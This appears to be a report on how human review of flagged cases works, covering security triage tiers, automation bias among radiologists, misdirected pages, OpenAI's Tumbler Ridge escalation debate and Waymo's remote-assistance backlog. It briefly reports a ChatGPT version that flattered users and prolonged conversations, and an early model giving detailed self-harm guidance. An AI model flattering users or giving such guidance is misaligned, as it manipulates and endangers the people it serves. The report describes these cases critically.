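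We also can't tell from a single incident how often remote assistants are wrong. Waymo had already notified the US road-safety regulator in December 2025 of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator is now reviewing whether the update worked. Most of the violations occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. Better software would reduce the risk if it made the car recognise the signals without help, but if the car still needed a remote assistant, its safety would depend on the assistant's answer. It is unclear how many of the other violations involved a remote assistant.

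### A case closed at tier 1 stays closed

Suppose that 100 real attacks reach a security operations centre. Tier 1 passes 80 of them to tier 2 and closes the other 20 as harmless. Tier 2 recognises 95% of the attacks it receives:

attacks caught = 100 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 76

Tier 1 closes 20 of the 24 attacks the centre misses. Hiring perfect experts for tier 2 would raise the number caught only from 76 to 80, because the experts never see those 20. If the centre instead improved tier 1 so that it passed on 90 attacks, and left tier 2 as it was, it would catch 85 or 86.

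The calculation unrealistically treats all attacks as equally hard to recognise. The 20 that tier 1 closed probably include the subtlest ones, and tier 2 might have caught fewer than 95% of those. Tier 2's 95% success rate comes from attacks that a beginner already found suspicious, so it is weak evidence of how well the experts would do on the rest.

Tier 1 can catch more attacks by lowering its threshold or by becoming more skilled, but the two affect tier 2's workload very differently. In the example with Anna and Ben, moving from Anna's threshold to Ben's raises the share of dangerous conversations caught from 70% to 90% but doubles the cases tier 2 must review, from 150 to 300. In the comparison of radiologists, greater skill raised the share of pneumonia cases caught by about as much, from 36 in 51 to 46 in 51, while alarms fell from 118 to 95.

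A lower threshold can still be worthwhile. If tier 2 recognises 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives, it catches 66 or 67 with Anna at tier 1 and 85 or 86 with Ben. Tier 2 might miss more when its workload doubles and its reviewers tire, but its success rate would have to fall below 74% before it caught fewer with Ben than with Anna. Longer waits may be a greater danger than these extra misses.

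### Are qualified reviewers enough?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide users towards professional care. It reports that this work led to a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. That result concerns the chatbot's replies and doesn't show how accurately a clinician would decide whether a particular user is in immediate danger.

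Qualified people can disagree about the same case. Suppose two clinicians read the same conversations and give the same yes-or-no answer in 75% of them. If every conversation has a right answer, one clinician is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates average at least 12.5%. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is wrong about 15% of the time. If they share a misconception, they could be wrong much more often, because they would agree on many of the wrong answers. High agreement between experts is some evidence that they are right, but their answers still need to be checked against what actually happened.

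Chan and colleagues studied radiologists who all had medical qualifications but still varied widely in skill. Skill had little relation to the rank of a radiologist's medical school. Older radiologists tended to be more skilled, as did those who spent a larger share of their work on chest X-rays. The more skilled also spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones, so some of the difference may come from effort. These are averages, and radiologists with similar skill had very different backgrounds. An employer hiring someone to read chest X-rays would learn more from how many the candidate reads than from which medical school they attended, and would learn even more from a test.

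A relevant qualification changes how people read an image. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* (2021) compares certified radiologists, doctors training in radiology, and trainees from other fields. The trainees from other fields reported fluid around the lungs less often than either radiology group, but suspected pneumonia in the right side of the chest more often than the certified radiologists did. A general reluctance to report disease would have lowered both rates, so the groups see different things in an X-ray, though we can't tell from these rates which group is right.

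### Does experience protect against a wrong AI suggestion?

Reviewers often see an AI system's label, summary or draft report before they form their own opinion, and they need to notice when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

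| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still rated most of the images incorrectly.

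An ordinary accuracy score could hide this difference. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, the inexperienced group would score 77% overall on these figures and the very experienced group 80%. The difference matters more in an oversight queue, because most flags are false alarms. But the radiologists were responding to a simulated product in an experiment, so real reviewers might follow wrong suggestions more or less often.

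Inexperienced people were also more easily misled in later experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers could be partly luck. The difference was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), where wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

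Training in the specific task may matter more than seniority. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation with trainee radiologists. Advanced trainees who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging remained accurate on cancers when the AI's estimates were misleading, while the accuracy of early-stage trainees nearly halved. The advanced group also had more experience overall, so the simulation can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of experience. Even when the AI was right, early-stage trainees put only 44% of cancers in the correct category, although they chose the correct next step for 92%.

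Inexperienced people also tend to gain the most when the AI is right. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) finds this pattern across studies of broken bones, where AI narrowed the gap between novices and experts without closing it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) cites an experiment by Ueda with 18 readers, in which AI made those with under five years' experience about as good at detecting lung nodules as those with ten years or more. Many other studies in that review had only one reader at a given level of experience, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of experience from that reader's habits.

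The gains and losses probably both come from deferring to the AI. Suppose a novice who is right 60% of the time alone copies an AI that is right 90% of the time. The novice's accuracy rises to 90%, but the novice no longer corrects any of the AI's mistakes and so adds no safeguard. An experienced colleague who improves from 85% to 92% gains less from the AI, but must be correcting some of its errors to score above 90%.

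Senior staff can need help too, especially outside their own specialty. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), specialists in emergency medicine used AI to look for air trapped around the lung. Their performance on subtle cases improved by 42.6 points, and the paper concludes that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". These specialists are highly qualified, but reading scans is only part of their job. Similarly, a former police officer hired to judge threats in chat conversations may have a good general background but lack the exact skill that the queue requires.

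Experts can also err by trusting AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own views, although both rested partly on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people can unlearn these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment made the opposite mistake, after watching the supposed AI get ten cases right in a row. The same reviewer might trust one tool too much and another too little, depending on how each has performed so far.

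The form of the advice can matter at every level of experience. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that, among 99 physicians, those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning tended to be more accurate than both a control group and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. The pattern was similar for physicians with more and less than 12 years of experience in radiology. Step-by-step reasoning may help because a reviewer can check each step, much as the student analysts in the university security centre could check an AI draft against its screenshots.

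## Why do cases reach the wrong person, or no one?

The radiologists and the remote assistant described above made mistakes on cases that had reached them. In other failures, the person who could have decided the case well never received it, or received it but had no power to act. Hospitals have measured some of these failures because their systems record who received each message. The best-known example at an AI company is the Tumbler Ridge case.

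### Pages sent to doctors who were off duty

Hospitals summon doctors with short messages called pages. Brian Wong and colleagues reported in 2009 that 1,409 of 10,190 pages (14%) went to the wrong doctor over two months at two Canadian teaching hospitals, according to *Getting the (Right) Doctor, Right Away* (Gupta and Khanna, 2016). About 15% of the misdirected pages concerned emergencies, and about another third needed a response within an hour. If that emergency share holds for all 1,409 misdirected pages, three or four emergency pages a day went to the wrong doctor.

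Kim (2009) explains in *Less is More*, an article from Wong's hospital, that a page counted as an error if the doctor who received it was off duty. The 14% therefore excludes pages that reached an on-duty doctor in the wrong specialty.

The wards kept pager numbers in several places, and staff struggled to keep them all up to date. The underlying problem is that a nurse needs whoever is responsible for the patient at that moment, and the doctor a personal pager number reaches may no longer be that person after a shift change. Nurses usually had to contact several people before they reached the right one.

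Gupta and Khanna describe a woman who became short of breath after hip surgery and then briefly lost her pulse. A radiologist saw on her X-ray that air had collected around a lung, which can be fatal within minutes, but couldn't find out which doctor to page. The radiologist had to phone the recovery unit and ask a nurse to look up the schedule. The doctor treated the patient as soon as the message arrived, and she recovered. Both doctors had the necessary skill, and the delay came entirely from working out whom to page.

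The harm from such errors is harder to establish. HealthLeaders Media's *Paging study finds that the doctor is often out* (2009) notes that Wong's team did not examine what happened to the patients. HCPLive's *One in Seven Pages is Sent to the Wrong Physician* points out that the team also did not measure whether the off-duty doctors answered and dealt with the problem themselves. Some probably did, in which case fewer emergency pages went unanswered than were misdirected.

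The usual remedy is to give the role its own pager number. In Wong's pilot scheme, nurses paged through a program linked to the doctors' schedules, and one resident in each team answered all the team's pages for a shift. At Gupta and Khanna's hospital, the patient's electronic record shows the responsible team and its pager number. The doctor starting a shift forwards that number to their own pager. The software warns staff if a patient has no responsible team or more than one. *Assigning a team-based pager for on-call physicians reduces paging errors* (Shieh, Chi and colleagues, 2014) reports that a similar change worked at another large teaching hospital. But these schemes still fail if the arriving doctor forgets to forward the number.

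Records of who knows what also go out of date. At Meta, software recommends colleagues to review each code change. An older version relied heavily on who had last edited the same lines, so it suggested people who had since moved to other projects. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) tested a replacement that drew on more recent activity. The actual reviewer was among its top three suggestions 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the older version.

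An engineer at Meta who is shown an unsuitable reviewer can choose someone else. In a later trial, the software moved less busy colleagues up the list, and the share of engineers who chose the top suggestion fell from 30% to 20%, apparently because they skipped people who lacked the expertise. When software routes flagged conversations, there is no engineer to correct its choice. If its list of Polish speakers still includes someone who has changed jobs, the Polish case may sit unread in that person's queue. Even an accurate list can lack necessary detail, as Meta's list of Arabic speakers may have when it didn't distinguish between dialects.

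### Two recipients and no owner

Sending a case to two people can add less safety than expected, because each may do less after learning that the other has the case too. If two doctors each overlooked 7% of alerts independently, both would overlook the same alert only about 0.5% of the time, but the real rate can be much higher.

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) covers 123,638 scans and X-rays from a US veterans' hospital in Houston and its satellite clinics. Radiologists marked 1,196 of them as abnormal enough to need action, and software alerted the clinician who had ordered the test. If that clinician was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, the patient's regular doctor also received an alert. Four weeks later, nobody had followed up 92 of the alerts (7.7%).

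Alerts sent to two clinicians had about twice the odds of going without timely follow-up as alerts sent to one (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). For example, if 6% of alerts with one recipient went without timely follow-up, about 11% of alerts with two would. Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was handling the result. When the researchers phoned clinicians about neglected alerts, seven volunteered that someone else was responsible.

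This result is only an association. The software sent a second alert only when someone other than the regular doctor had ordered the test, and these patients' care was already divided among several people. They might have had worse follow-up even with one alert. The second alert may also have prevented some missed follow-ups, since a different clinician responded to 40 of the 74 alerts that trainees never opened but somebody acted on. The confidence interval also includes values close to no difference.

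Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts that someone had opened and 9.7% of those nobody had opened, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These rates mean that someone had opened about 71 of the 92 alerts that got no follow-up. An audit that counted opened alerts as handled would have missed most of the failures, including some of the 11 in which the patient turned out to have a new cancer.

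Half of the neglected cases received appropriate action within a week of the researchers' phone call. A direct question to one person may have prompted this, although some clinicians might have acted anyway. Follow-up was much more likely when the radiologist had both sent the alert and spoken to a clinician, but radiologists probably phoned about the most urgent findings. Many hospitals let the radiologist decide whether to phone. *The rules of actionable reporting* describes a poll of 96 delegates at a 2026 radiology congress, in which 45% had no formal policy for alerting the doctor who had requested the scan.

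Meta's trial of naming one reviewer gives stronger evidence because it was randomised. Engineers there often ask a whole team to review a change, which lets each member assume that a colleague will do it. Rigby and colleagues randomly divided 12,500 engineers into two equal groups. When an engineer in the treatment group asked only a team for a review, the software also named one person, chosen at random from its top three suggestions. Naming a person cut time in review by 11.6%.

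Reviewers did not spend significantly less time on each change, so there was no sign that they had rushed. Changes that already had an individual reviewer did not take significantly longer, although one engineer had worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work.

The software picked people who knew the code, so this trial alone can't separate the effect of naming someone from the effect of naming someone suitable. In the earlier trial, a more accurate recommender did not significantly change review times, which suggests that most of the effect came from naming one person. But Rigby and colleagues measured speed, so the trial doesn't show whether named reviewers found more faults. The effect could also be much larger or smaller for threats or medical scans, where a neglected case does more harm than a delayed software change.

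Cases can also pass between teams that each think another should decide. Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, observed 12 wards in one English hospital trust for 55 hours. In one case, a patient's oxygen level fell and a nurse called a junior doctor, who told the nurse to call intensive care. Intensive care said to call the ear, nose and throat team, which didn't answer. Intensive care eventually came at the junior doctor's request, and the two specialist teams then disagreed about whether the patient needed a breathing tube in the neck.

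Patients placed on another specialty's ward had a similar problem. One ward coordinator called three different doctors to get such a patient reviewed, and said nobody wanted to take responsibility for these patients. An AI company could create the same problem by assigning violence cases to one team and self-harm cases to another. If a user writes about killing a relative and then himself, his case would fall to both teams, so the company needs a rule that makes one team responsible.

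### A danger that nobody was searching for

A case reaches no reviewer if the monitoring software isn't set up to detect that kind of danger. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for users in distress. Unlike understaffing, failing to monitor for a danger creates no backlog, so waiting times and the number of open cases can look excellent while thousands of people need help.

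In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a surge of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. The emails served as an escalated warning, but this route worked only for people who wrote to the company's leaders, and someone who is delusional may see nothing to report.

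In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." So the company had some of the relevant knowledge years before it began searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm.

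The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It's unclear how many a reviewer could have helped. Heavy chatbot use may be partly a symptom of a crisis that had already begun, and a company reviewer can do little for a stranger whose location and family they don't know.

A search for distress would also have produced a very long queue. After August 2025, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people. Spending five minutes on each person would take about 47,000 hours, a week's full-time work for nearly 1,200 reviewers. The company would have had to use software to select the most serious cases, hire many more people or find someone else to receive the alerts.

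OpenAI sends some alerts to people the user knows. Parents can receive one if their child appears to be planning self-harm, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. A relative may know far more about the user than any reviewer does, but could also be the cause of the distress.

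### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, some OpenAI employees wanted to alert the police about a user who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. Managers banned the account but decided not to tell the police.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the attack.

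OpenAI says the conversations did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", its standard for telling the police. The attack came about eight months after the debate, so on an ordinary reading of "imminent" the managers may have applied the standard correctly, in which case the standard itself was the problem. Or the conversations may have contained a threat clear enough to require action even under that standard. The text of the conversations would help to settle this, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share it with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

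British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Its central allegation, as described in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), is that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended calling the police. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The province wants damages to pay for the recovery from the shooting, including a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

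The province also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", a line that Owen (2026) quotes in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit further claims that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the attack. These claims have very different support:

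| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account and did not alert police before the attack | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| About a dozen employees debated the case, and some wanted to call the police | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| Altman personally took part in overruling them | The province alleges it, citing whistleblowers |
| One call could have prevented the attack | The province alleges it; the answer depends on what the police would have found and done |
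| OpenAI did not deliver its promised reforms | The province alleges it; OpenAI has announced several changes |

The failure of authority does not depend on Altman's personal role. If any one of the dozen employees had been free to call the police, the RCMP would probably have heard about the user in June 2025. It would also have heard about many other users who frightened at least one employee.

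A similar disagreement arose two months earlier over a new version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, warned that the version felt wrong because it flattered users and did too much to prolong conversations. The company released it anyway on a Friday because users had liked it in a test, then decided by Sunday to withdraw it. The public response quickly showed that the team had been right. A company that decides not to call the police usually doesn't get this kind of feedback, because it may never learn what the user did next.

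OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) observes that the total, just over two referrals a day, has no breakdown by place or outcome and no earlier quarter for comparison. An increase could mean that reviewers now have more freedom to act, that the software flags more conversations, or that more people use ChatGPT. The number of times managers overruled a reviewer who wanted to call the police would be a better measure of reviewers' authority. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026.

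Other announced changes rely less on the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. These measures are quicker than a police referral, but ending a conversation early could leave a reviewer with less evidence of what the user intends.

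### The privacy case for a high threshold

Many users objected when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that reviewers could pass conversations to the police. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described people as "incensed". They had reason to worry about mistakes as well as surveillance, because most people who write about violence are not planning any. They may be writing fiction, venting anger or describing a fear.

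Suppose again that software flags 99 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, and that good reviewers refer 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones to the police. The police receive 589 reports, 500 of them about harmless people. Each report may lead officers to question someone about words they thought were private, and an armed visit to a frightened person can itself cause harm.

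By the rule given earlier, referring these cases is still worthwhile if a miss is at least 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm (500 ÷ 89). A killing is far more than 5.6 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit. But most of the 89 dangerous users would not kill anyone, and the police could not stop all of those who would. If a referral prevented a killing in only one of the 89 cases, that one life would have to be weighed against 588 other police reports. Many people would still make the referrals, but the choice is less obvious.

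A stronger argument for restraint is that reporting some users to the police may also change how others behave. If users expect that mentioning a violent thought will bring the police, some will stop mentioning such thoughts to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to seek help, and others will move to a service with no reviewers. The company would then see fewer warnings, and its users might be no safer. The size of this effect is unclear, and it could be small among people who already assume that companies read their messages.

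These harms affect all users, so there is a reasonable case for letting senior managers set the threshold. A reviewer who has just read a frightening conversation is well placed to judge that user but sees little of how the threshold affects other users. Managers have their own bias, however, since a reputation for calling the police could lose the company customers. Setting the threshold before anyone knows which user it will affect would make that bias easier for outsiders to notice.

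### Staff who may call for help and don't

Giving reviewers more authority will not help if they are reluctant to use it. Many hospitals have a rapid response team of specialists whom ward staff can call when a patient's pulse, breathing or other vital signs pass set limits, but staff often fail to call them.

*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* describes a study by Shearer and colleagues (2012) at four Australian hospitals. The researchers checked the charts of 570 patients and found that 23 were unstable. Staff had failed to call the rapid response team for ten of them. In interviews about missed calls, 69% of staff had recognised that the patient met the criteria for a call, and 76% had been quite or very concerned. The most common reason for not calling was a belief that the ward had the situation under control. Twenty-three patients are too few to give a precise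 rate of missed calls, but lack of knowledge can't explain most of these failures.

One explanation is that junior staff may hesitate to escalate a case because they fear criticism from superiors. Ede and colleagues watched a tense exchange in which a doctor avoided eye contact with nursing staff and then stormed off. The observer noted that a less confident nurse would find it hard to raise a problem with someone so dismissive. But the review also cites a Brazilian study in which doctors delayed summoning the team in 29% of their cases, compared with 18% for nurses. Doctors may wait because they think they can manage alone, though those in the study may also have had more complicated patients.

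Staff can also wait to escalate until a case is more serious than the official threshold requires. In *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a review of interview studies, one participant complained that colleagues did not call the team because they thought a patient was "not sick enough", although the team was meant to intervene early. Ede and colleagues found that nurses often did not call again if a patient's warning score stayed at the same abnormal level. A reviewer of conversations might similarly get used to a user who makes a threat every week.

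*Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports that staff at one hospital fully followed the escalation protocol in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events, such as cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths. The hospital looked only at patients for whom something had gone wrong, so this does not show that the lapses caused these events. Staff may have broken the protocol just as often with patients who recovered.

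Escalation can also fail after someone has reported a problem. Before the 2013 data breach at the US retailer Target became public, security staff passed on alerts about the intruders' software, but the team that received them did not act in time. The staff who sent the alerts had already escalated the case, so more courage on their part would have changed little. Unlike the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police, they needed a colleague to investigate the alerts.

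## What happens at night, at weekends and in a surge?

A reviewer with the right expertise and full authority may be off duty when a case arrives. Conversations, scans and security alerts come in at every hour of the week, and occasionally several times faster than usual. To be ready for both, a company has to pay for people who will have little to do most of the time.

### What round-the-clock coverage costs

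A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave and training take up 22% of their paid time, each person is available for 31.2 hours a week, and the number needed rises to about 5.4. Covering three specialties, with one reviewer on duty in each, takes about 16 people. That number doesn't allow for overlap at handovers or a second reviewer on a busy night.

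Managers cut specialist seats first because those seats are nearly always idle. Suppose a service gets ten Polish-language threat cases a week, and each takes five minutes. A seat for a Polish speaker, staffed around the clock, would be in use for 50 minutes of the week's 168 hours, or 0.5% of the time, compared with 83% for the reviewer's seat in the 10-an-hour queue. Cutting the Polish seat outside office hours saves about four salaries and barely changes the queue's median wait.

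The Polish cases themselves wait much longer. If the speaker works from nine to six on weekdays, the week has four 15-hour gaps and one 63-hour gap. A case that arrives at a random moment in a gap waits half the gap on average, so if cases arrive evenly through the week:

mean wait = (4 × 15² + 63²) ÷ (2 × 168) = 14.5 hours

A gap's contribution to the mean wait grows with the square of its length, because a longer gap catches more cases and makes each of them wait longer. The weekend therefore accounts for most of the mean wait. Adding the same nine-to-six shift on Saturday and Sunday would cut the mean to 4.7 hours and take 18 more hours a week, or about 0.6 of a person. A company that can't afford full coverage gains most by breaking up its longest gap.

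Hospitals economise in similar ways. Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025), in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, cite surveys in which 38–43% of institutions have only trainees reading children's scans for at least part of the night, with a senior radiologist reviewing them later. Others rotate their daytime staff, hire remote radiologists or employ a dedicated night team. General radiologists and children's specialists have disagreed seriously on as many as 21.7% of scans, but that figure comes from second opinions, which doctors probably request for harder cases.

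Money alone may not fill the night shifts, since there are too few pediatric radiologists and many dislike the hours. Of those who left after-hours jobs, 67% did so within three years. Dedicated teams most often work seven nights in a row and then take 14 days off, so covering one night position takes three radiologists. Radiologists on this schedule were more likely to expect to stay than those with only one week off, even though guidance from other fields recommends no more than three nights in a row.

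### Do patients get a worse response out of hours?

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs and sets out how staff should respond at each level. Kolic, McCartney and colleagues (2014), in *Factors affecting the clinical response to National Early Warning score triggers*, followed 200 patients through their first 24 hours on a London ward. Staff responded inadequately to 56% of patients at weekends and 32% on weekdays. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an inadequate response were about three times as high at weekends as on weekdays (odds ratio 3.08, 95% confidence interval 1.27 to 7.46). But responses were no worse at night (34% inadequate) than by day (38%).

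The weekend result comes from only about 36 patients. The paper also gives an overall rate of 27%, lower than both the weekday and weekend rates, so at least one figure must be wrong or based on different patients. All of the roughly 14 patients who scored five or more received an inadequate response, so the ward seems to have had trouble with its sickest patients at any hour.

Vollam, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care*, studied patients who moved from intensive care to an ordinary ward at three British hospitals. They counted any move after 16:00 as out of hours, because a patient who arrives later may miss the regular medical team, which hands over to on-call doctors around 17:00.

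| | Moved out of hours | Moved in hours |
|---|---|---|
| High warning score on arrival | 12 of 28 | 2 of 12 |
| Staff escalated the high score as the protocol required | 2 of 12 | 2 of 2 |
| A doctor saw the patient within six hours | 7 of 28 | 9 of 12 |
| Poor handover documents | 16 of 28 | 8 of 12 |

We can't infer typical rates from these 40 cases, because the researchers picked 20 patients whose deaths an earlier review had judged probably avoidable and 20 survivors for contrast. But the table does show that handover documents were about as poor by day as by night, so they don't explain why so few night arrivals saw a doctor. Interviewed staff blamed a shortage of people and experience. One doctor said newly qualified colleagues covered far more patients at night than by day and knew none of them.

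### Tired reviewers, fewer reviewers or harder cases?

Out-of-hours decisions may be worse because staff are tired, fewer are on duty, or the cases are harder. Each cause needs a different remedy. Shorter shifts help with fatigue, but they could make understaffing worse by spreading the same people over more shifts.

Harder cases clearly played some part in Vollam and colleagues' sample, where 43% of the patients who moved out of hours arrived with a high warning score, compared with 17% of the others. But in the UK's national audit of cardiac arrests in hospital, Robinson, Smith and Power (2015) found worse survival at night and at weekends even after adjusting for differences between patients, and concluded that differences in organisation or care appeared to be responsible. In network security, hard cases could cluster at night because an intruder who knows a centre's hours can wait for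 the analysts to go home.

Aquino and colleagues describe an experiment on fatigue in which the same radiologists looked for fractures in 20 bone X-rays after a nine-hour day shift and after a nine-hour night shift. After the night shift they were less accurate and took 36 seconds per case instead of 25. A reviewer in the 10-an-hour queue who slowed by the same proportion would need over seven minutes per case and could decide only eight an hour. The queue would then grow all night, even with normal arrivals and full staffing.

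Effects in everyday practice look smaller. In a large comparison that Aquino and colleagues cite, serious disagreements about ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans rose from 0.13% by day to 0.14% overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels they rose from 0.15% to 0.23%, so night work may do more harm on complex images. Another study found the fewest errors between 10 pm and 7 am, even though radiologists handled the most cases per hour during that shift.

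The largest study of long shifts is *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), which covers 2.9 million examinations at a company whose radiologists read images remotely. Quality checks found 4,294 major errors, or 0.15% of examinations. These errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours.

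Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This looks like proof that heavy workloads cause mistakes, but a shift with more examinations also has more chances for one. If every examination carried the same small risk of error, the average for shifts with an error would be about:

mean + variance ÷ mean = 67.6 + 60.2² ÷ 67.6 = 121 examinations

The observed 119 is almost exactly what a constant error rate would produce. A heavy workload might still make radiologists less accurate, but these averages don't show it.

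The late peak needs similarly careful interpretation, because radiologists who read more images late in a shift would make more errors then even if they were not tired. An error rate per image accounts for the number of images read. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. The trainees' reports differed seriously from the final version for 2% of images in the last two hours of the shift and 1% earlier.

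The opposite happened at a hospital in Shanghai. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, counted how often senior radiologists made medically important corrections to 8,338 reports by junior ones. The correction rate fell from 29% to 22% over the day shift and from 23% to 19% over the night shift. But the night workload also fell, from 30 reports an hour early in the shift to 10 after 2 am, and everyone had at least 24 hours' rest before a night shift. The seniors were working shifts too, so the rate may have fallen partly because they had begun to miss errors.

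*Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* found no significant difference in accuracy between shifts, even though average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next over the day.

The evidence against very long shifts is reasonably good, but the evidence against night work itself is mixed. Rested reviewers with enough time for each case may do well at 3 am. The hospital evidence points more towards a shortage of staff, especially experienced staff, though it can't rule out the other explanations.

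### The San Francisco power cut

Normal staffing can also fail in the middle of the day if enough cases arrive together. In the one-reviewer queue, a lasting rise from 10 to 11 cases an hour lifts the mean wait from 25 to 55 minutes. Even a short surge causes delays after it ends. If 20 cases arrive in one hour and the reviewer decides 12, eight are left over. When arrivals return to 10 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only two cases an hour and takes four hours to clear.

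A large operation can absorb random clusters of requests but not a surge with a common cause. Suppose 800 driverless cars each request help once every two hours. The company receives about 400 requests an hour and, if the requests are independent, rarely more than 450. If one event makes every car request help every 20 minutes, the company receives 2,400 an hour.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a "concentrated spike" of requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for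 an answer stood still at intersections and added to the traffic jams.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator, some traffic lights had failed by noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help began to far exceed their usual number, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its ride service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

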